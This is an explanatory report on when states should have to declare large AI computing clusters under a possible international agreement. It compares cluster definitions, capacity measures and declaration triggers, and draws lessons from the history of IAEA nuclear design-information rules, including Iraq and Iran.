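# Declaring AI clusters under construction, expansion and reconfiguration

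## What does declaring an AI cluster mean, and why does the date matter?

A declaration is a formal statement that a state makes to an international inspectorate about the location, purpose and size of a facility on its territory. Inspectors can then visit the facility to check the statement. Nuclear and chemical arms control have worked this way for decades. States declare their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, declare chemical plants to an inspectorate in The Hague. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring and 97 declared facilities for producing chemical weapons.

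Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the most advanced AI development, drafted a treaty under which states would declare their large computing clusters, keep a register of them and give notice before moving chips. Hardware is the natural thing to declare because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and developing a leading model takes thousands of them, whereas anyone can copy software in seconds. A "Coalition Technical Body" would carry out inspections and answer to a council with two founding members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

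No international agreement in force in December 2026 obliges a state to declare its AI clusters, and such declarations exist only in proposals so far. Two events that year came closest. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but founding the body does not oblige its members to report their hardware. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but their call created no duty.

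### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a state declares three clusters, with the right address and number of chips for each, but omits a fourth. The declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could visit the three declared sites every week, find no errors, and still not know about the fourth.

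*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification in almost the same way. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second check means accounting for everything that known data centers do and establishing that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. The paper is more concerned with how states use chips than with when they declare buildings, but the distinction applies to both.

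Completeness is the harder of the two to establish, especially for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 top-end chips are difficult to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

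The date by which a cluster must be declared matters even before its chips are switched on. Suppose a satellite photograph shows a half-finished hall with a very large power connection on an undeclared site. The state has broken the agreement if clusters must be declared once their owners have settled the design, but not yet if they must be declared only when the equipment goes into service. If the agreement sets no date, the photograph can't establish a violation, because the state can always say it planned to declare the site later.

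### Chips, clusters and where a cluster ends

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, which performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Because other chips are faster or slower, proposals often count chips in H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

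Developers use these chips for training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run changes them repeatedly until the model performs well on its data. The size of a run is the total number of operations it takes. For leading models, this number is so large that people write it in powers of ten. No single chip could finish such a run in a useful time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. The chips must keep exchanging partial results, which requires a network fast enough that they do not spend most of their time waiting.

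A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one computation. A campus is a single site with several data center buildings, and it may hold one cluster or several. The number of clusters depends on the cables and on how the operator has configured the network, so nobody can tell it by counting buildings.

"Linked closely enough" is too vague for a treaty, and published definitions that put numbers on it can differ enormously. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if a network lets them work on a task together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each therefore qualify if they are in one building. The bandwidth threshold is 25 gigabits a second because connections outside data centers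 are slower than that, and the capacity threshold is 16 H100-equivalents because very few private individuals own that many chips.

The other definition comes from a domestic proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). This draft regulation, which was not enacted, would have required companies to report large clusters and training runs to their own government every quarter. Such reports are not declarations in the treaty sense, but a government would need something like them to make accurate declarations. The proposal covers machines "transitively connected" by data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C,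 then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no cable connects them directly.

About 101,000 H100s at full speed can perform 10^20 16-bit operations a second, so the American threshold is more than 6,000 times higher than the treaty draft's. But the American proposal does not specify a number format, which makes its threshold inexact. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so about 50,000 would reach the threshold if it counted 8-bit operations. The treaty draft avoids this problem by defining its unit in a way that adjusts for number length.

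The two texts differ just as sharply on the role of the network. Suppose an invented campus has two halls of 60,000 H100-equivalents each, connected only by a slow link. Under the treaty draft, it is a covered cluster from the start because the chips share a site. Under the Commerce wording, it is not covered, because neither hall reaches 10^20 on a 16-bit count. If the operator then installs a faster link between the halls, the campus becomes a single cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents and exceeds the Commerce threshold without adding any chips.

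### Four ways to measure the same site

Even with an agreed definition, there are several truthful ways to state the size of a site under construction. The table gives four for another invented campus that is partly built.

| Measure | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | The computing speed the site is to reach when finished | 100,000 |
| Installed capacity | The combined maximum speed of all chips physically on the site, linked or not | 60,000 |
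| Connected capacity | The combined maximum speed of the chips joined by one fast network | 40,000 |
| Measured peak | The highest use actually recorded over a stated period | 16,000 |

The last figure is so low because chips in real use spend some of their time waiting for data, memory and one another, which keeps them below their theoretical top speed. The 40,000 connected chips here have never exceeded 40% of their combined top speed, which is equivalent to 16,000 chips running at full speed.

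Suppose an agreement sets its threshold, the size above which a state must declare a cluster, at 50,000. The campus is over the threshold by planned and installed capacity but under it by connected capacity and measured peak, so the state could say the campus is under it using only accurate figures. The agreement therefore needs to specify which measure the threshold applies to. Both definitions above rely on theoretical maximum speed, so neither is based on measured use. The treaty draft comes close to counting installed capacity, because it treats chips on one site as a cluster regardless of wiring, while the Commerce proposal counts connected capacity.

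An agreement also needs a trigger, the event or measurement that makes the cluster declarable. The three main candidates fall at different points in the life of a site.

- **Planned capacity.** The state declares once its plans, or those of a company on its territory, show a site that will exceed the threshold. Inspectors hear of it early, when there may be little to see except drawings and earthworks, and some of those plans will change.
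- **Commissioning.** The state declares when the operator powers up the installed equipment, tests it and accepts it for use. By then there are real chips to count, by installed or by connected capacity, but the cluster is ready to work.
- **Measured peak.** The state declares when records of use pass the threshold. This catches only clusters that somebody has in fact used heavily, and it catches them afterwards.

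A notice period, the minimum time between a declaration and the event it announces, can make any of these dates earlier. For example, a rule might require a declaration 60 days before commissioning. A notice period works poorly with measured peak, because nobody can report a measurement before making it.

### What a month of delay is worth

How much the choice of trigger matters depends on how much a cluster can do before anyone outside hears of it. The number of operations is the number of chips, times the maximum speed of each, times the share of that speed they really achieve (their utilization), times the seconds that pass. For 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization over 30 days:

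100,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

A cluster of this size is large but not exceptional. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is around 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 such clusters.

AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. But when Kaplan (2026) published data on Anthropic's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, he also disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had set new performance records. A cluster that a state declares one month late could therefore, in principle, already have trained a model of that class.

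This is true only "in principle" because the calculation assumes that the cluster runs well from its first day, which a new one probably will not, and that the developer already has the data, the code and the experience of many earlier experiments. "Most" also allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the company's largest models may well have used more, and worked through the case in which one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, needed 3 × 10^26. The example cluster would take about three months to reach that total.

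| Size of training run | Why the size is of interest | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Above this the treaty draft bans training | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | Lower regulatory threshold that Anthropic now recommends | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | Most Claude models of 2026 took less | 29 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's assumption for Claude Fable 5.0 | 88 days |

The same delay matters far less for a small cluster. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization do about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in 30 days, a little more than the 10^22 at which the treaty draft starts to require approval for training runs. A late declaration at that size is still a breach, but the delay could not hide the training of a leading model. This supports stricter deadlines for larger sites, and perhaps more than one deadline in the same agreement.

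Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish was talking about the regulation of models, but the same arithmetic applies to declaring clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that needs a month for a run of 10^26 operations can finish a run of 10^25 within three days, and a cluster of 10,000 can finish the smaller run in a month.

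## How is a large AI cluster built, extended, rewired and retired?

To build a large AI cluster, a developer secures a site and electricity, puts up a building, installs power and cooling equipment, receives the chips, connects them, tests everything and starts the first large job. A single hall goes through these stages roughly in that order. On a campus with several halls, the stages overlap, because one hall can be running jobs while another still lacks cooling.

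Most of the dated evidence comes from Epoch AI, which follows large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its size figures are estimates, many of them inferred from the cooling equipment outside a building. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its estimates of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The conversion to H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit speed, which makes little difference here because newer NVIDIA chips gain about as much from 8-bit numbers as the H100 does. Each total covers a whole site, and Epoch AI warns in *Data centers* that the buildings "may or may not be networked together", so the totals are closer to installed capacity than to connected capacity.

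### From the site to the first large job

A large AI cluster's electricity supply is supposed to come first. The campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the site's first substation to 2022, about two years before land clearing for the data centers began.

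But companies in a hurry do not wait for grid power. To power Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. The data center tracker Cleanview found the site running in 2026 without any power from the local utility. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX builds its newest sites so fast that it often finds a power supply only midway through construction.

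Constructing a building on empty land can take about a year. At Abilene, the first building looked close to finished in late June 2025, 13 months after land clearing began. Builders install the power and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, towards the end of this period. An AI hall needs a lot of both because a single cabinet, or rack, of 72 recent NVIDIA chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, which Epoch AI puts at about ten times the draw of a rack in other data centers.

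Chips can arrive before the building is ready. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering racks in June 2025, although interior work was scheduled to run until September. Epoch AI thinks that about three months were enough to bring 50,000 chips, or roughly 700 racks, into service there. For sites it knows less about, it assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold.

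Short cables link the chips within a rack. Technicians then connect the racks through switches and optical fiber to form one cluster. Much of this work happens while other racks are still arriving. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* allows a default of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, covering interior work, racks and network together. It adds time if power or cooling is still missing.

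Engineers test the building's own systems before they put expensive chips in it. *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers*, Giga Energy's description of its own process, lists the usual checks: an artificial load on the power supply, a simulated grid failure to see whether the backup takes over, and tests of the generators and cooling. The company starts these checks while installation continues and sets aside months 8 to 10 of a project for final commissioning. The chips then go through burn-in, a period of sustained heavy work that makes weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. The buyer then runs acceptance tests to check that the chips and the network reach the promised speed. Operators rarely publish how long burn-in and acceptance take.

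Even then, the cluster may not be running any large job. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes a lag between when a data center becomes operational and when its chips do. Epoch AI compared companies' announcements and found that some call a site operational once it draws power, and others only once a cluster is online. A treaty that used "operational" as its trigger without defining the word would have the same ambiguity.

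The stages can overlap on a single campus. At Abilene on September 26, 2025, Building 1 was in full operation. Trucks and construction equipment still stood around Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, Building 4 had a complete roof, and work on the campus's main substation was still under way.

### Four documented sites

The table combines the Abilene dates with those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

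| Site | First work on site | First large cluster running | Size at that date | Latest or projected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 276,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 | 278,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | June 2025 | December 2026 (expected) | 253,000 | 2,021,000 (projected for January 2028) |

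**Memphis.** xAI built Colossus 1 quickly because it moved into a former Electrolux factory. SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its public share sale, that it brought Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips online in 122 days. It claims 91 days for the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 and 64 days for the next 110,000, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site.

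The 122 days roughly match Epoch AI's dates, but the 91 days do not. Epoch AI's timeline has 233 days between the first land clearing at Colossus 2 and the first working cluster. SpaceX, which was presenting itself to investors, probably started counting from a later stage of the work. If a treaty required notice a set time before "the start of construction", a state and its inspectors could disagree by months about when construction started.

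Colossus 1 then grew in steps. It had about 200,000 chips by February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them, and it received 30,000 of a newer type that July. In September the estimate of its usable capacity fell by about a quarter, from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, because workers had removed some of the chillers before the replacement cooling and a new substation were ready. The chips presumably stayed in the building, so installed capacity did not change. The estimate recovered by November.

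At Colossus 2, halls now go up in months. The trade outlet Broadband Breakfast quotes a July 2026 post by Musk about "Minihard", a new hall for 220,000 chips, or about 556,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Minihard's construction time at about five months and expect another building nearby to take about four.

An existing building shortens the process further. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on December 30 that xAI had just bought a warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, to turn into a data center. The company expected to begin operations there in February 2026, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office. From Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 in late 2026, the company's largest site grew almost fifteenfold, doubling about every seven months.

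At Abilene, the other seven buildings followed the first within about 13 months. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight. Epoch AI extrapolated its date for the last two, November 1, from the pace of the earlier ones. Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so a government preparing a declaration might have to ask all three.

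According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then joined Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The neighboring halls will therefore have different users, and whether a network will ever connect them cannot be inferred from their position.

**Abu Dhabi.** The presidents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States unveiled the largest of these projects on May 15, 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus on 10 square miles, with a 1-gigawatt first phase. Epoch AI projects that the first phase will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the full campus would hold about 10 million, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world today.

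That plan may already be out of date. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan after Iran's missile and drone attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. The first phase is going ahead near Abu Dhabi, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Epoch AI's December date is a forecast based on a satellite image from November 2025. If the sources are right, a state that had declared the full campus in May 2025 would now have to correct the location of up to four-fifths of it.

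### How a working cluster changes

New halls are the most visible kind of change, and the Memphis and Abilene sites grew mainly by adding them. A new hall adds installed capacity when its chips arrive, and connected capacity once the operator links it to the rest of the cluster.

**Newer chips in old halls.** An operator can also raise a hall's capacity by installing newer chips, without extending the building. The 30,000 newer chips that xAI added at Colossus 1 in July 2025 were worth 76,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. xAI added them to the chips already there, but the same ratio gives an idea of what a replacement would do. If an operator replaced a hall's 25,000 H100s with the same number of the newer chips, the hall's capacity would rise to about 63,000 H100-equivalents.

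Electricity limits such a swap. Judging by Epoch AI's power figures for Colossus 1, the hall would need about 50% more power. Without it, the operator could run about 17,000 of the newer chips, or 43,000 H100-equivalents, which is still 70% more computing capacity than before, from fewer chips. The newer racks also give off more heat in less space, so an old hall may need new cooling first.

Reconfiguration, a change in how existing chips are linked, needs no new hardware. On an ordinary network, administrators can use software to separate two groups of chips or assign both to the same job. Google goes further by connecting its own AI chips, called TPUs, through optical circuit switches.

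An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, looks up the address on each packet of data and sends the packet on. An optical circuit switch uses an array of tiny mirrors to reflect light from one fiber straight into another, without converting it to electrical signals or reading addresses. When software tilts a mirror, the light enters a different fiber, which creates a direct connection between two groups of chips that didn't have one before.

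In the fourth generation of Google's TPU machines, optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips into a machine of up to 4,096. A full machine can work as one cluster of 4,096 chips, as 64 clusters of 64, or as a mixture of sizes in between. The switches change the connections by moving mirrors, which takes milliseconds and requires no recabling. The machine's connected capacity depends on whether one counts only the links in use or all the links the switches could make. One of the harder questions for an agreement is whether such a change should require a new declaration.

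**Links between distant sites.** Developers can also try to combine several campuses into one cluster, but SpaceX found this difficult. It had planned to train its most advanced models across three facilities. When it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, it ran into network delays, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Aging network equipment made the delays worse, as did the mix of chip generations at Colossus 1, because faster chips had to wait for slower ones.

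Distance alone accounts for a small part of such delays, but chips could do a lot of work in that time. Light takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through fiber, long enough for an H100 at full speed to perform about 80 billion operations. The delay recurs with every exchange of results. Engineers can offset some of it by giving the chips other work to do while they wait.

Training across several data centers can be practical despite SpaceX's trouble, and SemiAnalysis calls Google a master of it. Epoch AI expected most developers to keep training at single sites for about two years, because the largest sites were growing quickly enough and long links add points of failure. It also saw a reason to spread training out, since developers could then use spare electricity wherever it is available. A state could then have several campuses, each below a treaty's threshold, that work together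 as a cluster above it.

### How long chips stay in service

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last in practice. NVIDIA introduced the A100, the predecessor of the H100, in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*, a small data center in Georgia with about 12,000 chips was probably still using A100s alongside H100s in August 2026. A chip design can therefore remain useful for at least six years, although the chips in Atlanta may be newer.

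Chips that are no longer the best for training leading models are still valuable. After SpaceX gave up on using Colossus 1 as part of its larger cluster, it rented the whole site to Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web. Musk called it a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and said that SpaceX might need the capacity back. The building, the chips and their combined speed did not change, so a declaration that named only the owner and the capacity would have stayed correct, even though a different company was now using the entire cluster.

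Other old chips move to lighter work on the same site, such as answering users' requests, or go to another site or buyer. Some end up as spare parts or scrap. Only scrapped chips drop out of the world's computing capacity, so an empty hall doesn't prove that its chips have been scrapped.

### Campus A, a worked example

Campus A is an invented site with four halls of 25,000 H100s each. An invented agreement requires states to declare clusters above 60,000 H100-equivalents but does not specify which measure of capacity counts. In the table, a hall's chips count as installed from the day it opens, although in reality they would arrive weeks or months earlier. Where the halls form several clusters, the last column gives the largest.

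| Month | Event | Installed capacity | Connected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides to build all four halls | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Construction begins | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Hall 1 opens | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 15 | Hall 2 opens | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 16 | The operator joins halls 1 and 2 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 18 | Hall 3 opens | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| 21 | Hall 4 opens, and the operator joins halls 3 and 4 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
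| 22 | The operator joins all four halls | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 25 | The first job on more than 60,000 chips runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The schedule is plausible for 2026. Campus A opens its first hall nine months after construction starts, which is faster than Abilene and slower than Colossus 1. Campus A is small compared with these sites, though. A single building at Abilene has more computing power than Campus A's four halls combined.

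Campus A passes the threshold at month 0 by planned capacity, at month 18 by installed capacity and at month 22 by connected capacity. By measured peak, it passes at month 25 if the agreement counts the chips a job occupies. If the agreement instead counts the operations those chips perform, the whole campus would peak at 40,000 at 40% utilization and might never pass the threshold.

The campus can do a lot of work before the later of these dates. From month 16, halls 1 and 2 form a cluster of 50,000 chips. At 40% utilization, this cluster completes a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, so it could finish three such runs in a row before the operator joins all four halls at month 22.

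## When must a new nuclear plant be declared, and why did that date move earlier?

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without having nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. Until 1992, the usual deadline was 180 days before the plant received its first nuclear material. Nuclear plants can take years to build, so the change could bring a declaration forward by years. Negotiators of an AI agreement must also choose whether to tie the deadline to the decision to build a cluster or to the arrival of its chips, which turn an empty hall into a working cluster.

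### The original deadline

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. They are based on a model agreement from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153, and each NPT member without nuclear weapons signs its own version. The negotiators built the model around nuclear material because they saw obtaining it as the main hurdle to making a weapon, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy.

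Paragraph 42 of the model requires a state to provide design information, which describes a plant's purpose, capacity, layout and equipment, "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". It leaves the deadlines to subsidiary arrangements, a technical document that each state agrees separately with the IAEA. As Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, the two sides settle these arrangements in an exchange of letters. The arrangements need no formal signature and no approval from the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that decide safeguards policy. They are confidential, and neither side can change them without the other's consent.

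Code 3.1 of the arrangements covers design information. It originally required states to submit a completed questionnaire "normally" no later than 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. In practice, states sent the information between 30 and 180 days ahead. The IAEA had considered 180 days long enough to check the design and plan how to account for the material. The deadline helped with that planning but did little to expose secret plants.

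### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq was an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider rights. They discovered a large secret weapons program, part of which had operated in buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones they had been visiting.

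Two of the program's production sites elsewhere in the country were already working with nuclear material. Al Jesira converted uranium into other chemical forms, and Al Tarmiya enriched it. Iraq had clearly broken its agreement by hiding that material.

Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, by contrast, were at an advanced stage of construction but had not reached the point of receiving nuclear material. Ash Sharqat was to be a second plant for enriching uranium with electromagnets, Al Furat belonged to the gas-centrifuge program, and Al Atheer was for developing and making the weapons. As Rosenthal and colleagues note, Iraq had no firm duty to tell the IAEA about these sites until 180 days before the material arrived.

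Iraq was unlikely to declare a secret weapons program on time under any rule. The deadline matters more for its effect on what outsiders can do when they hear of such a site. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on a tip. Inspectors could visit an undeclared site only through a special inspection, which was rarely used and would have required much stronger evidence.

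The 180-day rule also made a breach hard to prove. Evidence of construction was not enough without evidence of when the state planned to bring in nuclear material, and only the state knew that. The half-finished data center hall in the satellite photograph presents the same problem.

### The case for earlier notice

Rosenthal and colleagues describe two faults in the old deadline. A state that never intended to declare a plant could finish it, or nearly finish it, without breaking its agreement. Even when a state intended to declare a plant, its notice often came too late for inspectors to check details that are easy to see only during construction. For example, pipes that are in plain view may be behind concrete a month later.

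The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, explained the change in a paper to the Board in November 1991. They wanted to make it harder for a state to bring a plant into operation without the IAEA's knowledge. They also wanted to remove any ambiguity about whether a state meant to put a new plant under safeguards. An undeclared, half-built plant may be a future civilian plant or part of a weapons program, and the old rule allowed a state to leave this unclear.

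The remaining aim was to give the IAEA time to prepare, for reasons set out in a later version of the paper. While a plant is still being designed, designers can add features that make nuclear material easier to track, but such changes are difficult afterwards. Inspectors may need to install their own equipment during construction. The IAEA may also have to do research for an unfamiliar type of plant and find money in its budget.

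### The Board's objections and the compromise

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia fully supported the proposal. It would have burdened them little, because the NPT does not require states with nuclear weapons to accept these agreements. Most of the doubts came from states that would have to comply.

Germany argued that it would be difficult to tell which information was relevant at the very start of a project, and Canada, Cuba and Egypt agreed. India and Zaire considered such early information too trivial to be worth the expense of collecting. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign firms sometimes helped design a plant, so a state would need their consent before it could pass on the drawings. India and Pakistan preferred better enforcement of the existing rules to new ones.

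Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states provide the information in stages. The Secretariat adopted this idea in its revised proposal, which the Board approved in February 1992. The proposal kept the early trigger but required only a little information at that point. This answers much of Germany's objection, since a state that has just decided to build a plant has a rough idea of its purpose, size and location, even if it knows little else.

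Bulgaria's objection is harder to answer, and it would also apply to AI clusters, because several companies can share one site, as they do at Abilene.

### The 1992 rule, step by step

The new version is known as modified Code 3.1. The deadlines in the table come from the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the template for these documents. The last column applies them to an invented enrichment plant. The government decides to build it on January 1, 2030, construction starts on January 1, 2032, and the first uranium arrives on January 1, 2037.

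| What the state provides | Deadline | Example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build the plant or to authorize its construction, whichever comes first | January 2030 |
| Further details of the design | As the design develops, early in each phase from project definition to commissioning | 2030 to 2036 |
| Questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before construction starts | July 2031 |
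| Questionnaire based on the plant as built | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives | July 2036 |

Under the old rule, the government could have waited until July 2036 to first report the plant. The new rule requires the first notice six and a half years earlier. It keeps the old deadline as its last step because the IAEA still needs an accurate description of the finished plant before material arrives.

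Under the Board's 1992 paper, a state should first provide information in the project-definition phase. It should identify the plant and give its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location, along with whatever is already available about the layout and the flow of material. The state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises and let the IAEA examine them there.

Under the template, a state that cannot complete a questionnaire on time can agree on a later date with the IAEA. A plant that is already under construction when a state's agreement takes effect counts as an existing facility, and the state has 60 days to provide its design information. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, since many large campuses would be half built when it took effect. Other lines of the code cover changes to existing plants, and the IAEA's right to check a plant's design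 continues after the plant closes.

The Board made these changes without amending INFCIRC/153. Rockwood describes the decision as interpreting "as early as possible" in paragraph 42 to mean as soon as the state had decided to build. This avoided renegotiating the treaty-level agreements. But individual states' subsidiary arrangements still contained the old 180-day deadline, and the IAEA needed each state's consent to replace it.

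States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most safeguards procedures. In 2005 the IAEA's Board tightened the conditions, so a state no longer qualifies once it has decided to build a nuclear plant, and it must notify the IAEA of that decision at once. An AI agreement that exempted states with little computing power could similarly end the exemption when a state decides to build an AI cluster, before any chips arrive.

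### Ten-year plans

Even a declaration made at the decision to build covers only one plant. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, also requires a state to tell the IAEA its general plans for the next ten years. Under Article 2.a.(x), these plans cover the development of the state's nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of activities from uranium mining to waste), including research and development. The state provides plans that its own authorities have approved and updates them every year.

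Such a plan contains much less detail than design information. It might show that a state expects to enrich its own reactor fuel within a decade, without giving a site or a layout. Inspectors can compare it with what they see later. They would immediately question a new enrichment plant if the country's plans contained no enrichment, or if the plant were much larger than the planned reactors could need.

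The two duties also have different legal bases. In its 1996 review of options, the Secretariat listed early design information among the measures that the IAEA could take under its existing authority, and information on planned activities among those that needed new authority. Only states that have accepted an Additional Protocol must therefore submit ten-year plans. The drafters of an AI treaty could include both duties from the start.

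### Iran's dispute with the IAEA

Iran has tested the 1992 rule more than any other state. Its safeguards agreement dates from 1974, and the subsidiary arrangements it agreed to in 1976 included the 180-day deadline. It accepted modified Code 3.1 only in February 2003, after an exile group exposed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. On March 29, 2007, five days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version.

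Iran's government accepted the modified code in 2003, but Iran later argued that the 1976 text still applied because its parliament had never ratified the change.

The IAEA replied that Iran could not change or suspend the code on its own. It cited Article 39 of Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published in *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). The article allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement" between Iran and the IAEA. The agreement has no provision for one side to suspend them.

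The IAEA has the stronger case. Article 39 also lets the two sides change the arrangements without amending the agreement, so the 2003 change did not require ratification under the agreement. Iran would have had a better argument if it had never accepted the modified code, because the Board cannot rewrite a state's subsidiary arrangements without its consent. In June 2010 the Security Council sided with the IAEA in resolution 1929, which ordered Iran to apply the modified code and reaffirmed that Iran could not change it unilaterally.

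No arbitrator has settled the question. Safeguards agreements provide for binding arbitration of such disputes, but Rockwood found in 2013 that nobody had ever used it.

In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and the United Kingdom revealed the site publicly. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran said it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, and it expected to start the plant in 2011. Its notice was therefore months early under the 1976 rule but about two years late under the 1992 rule.

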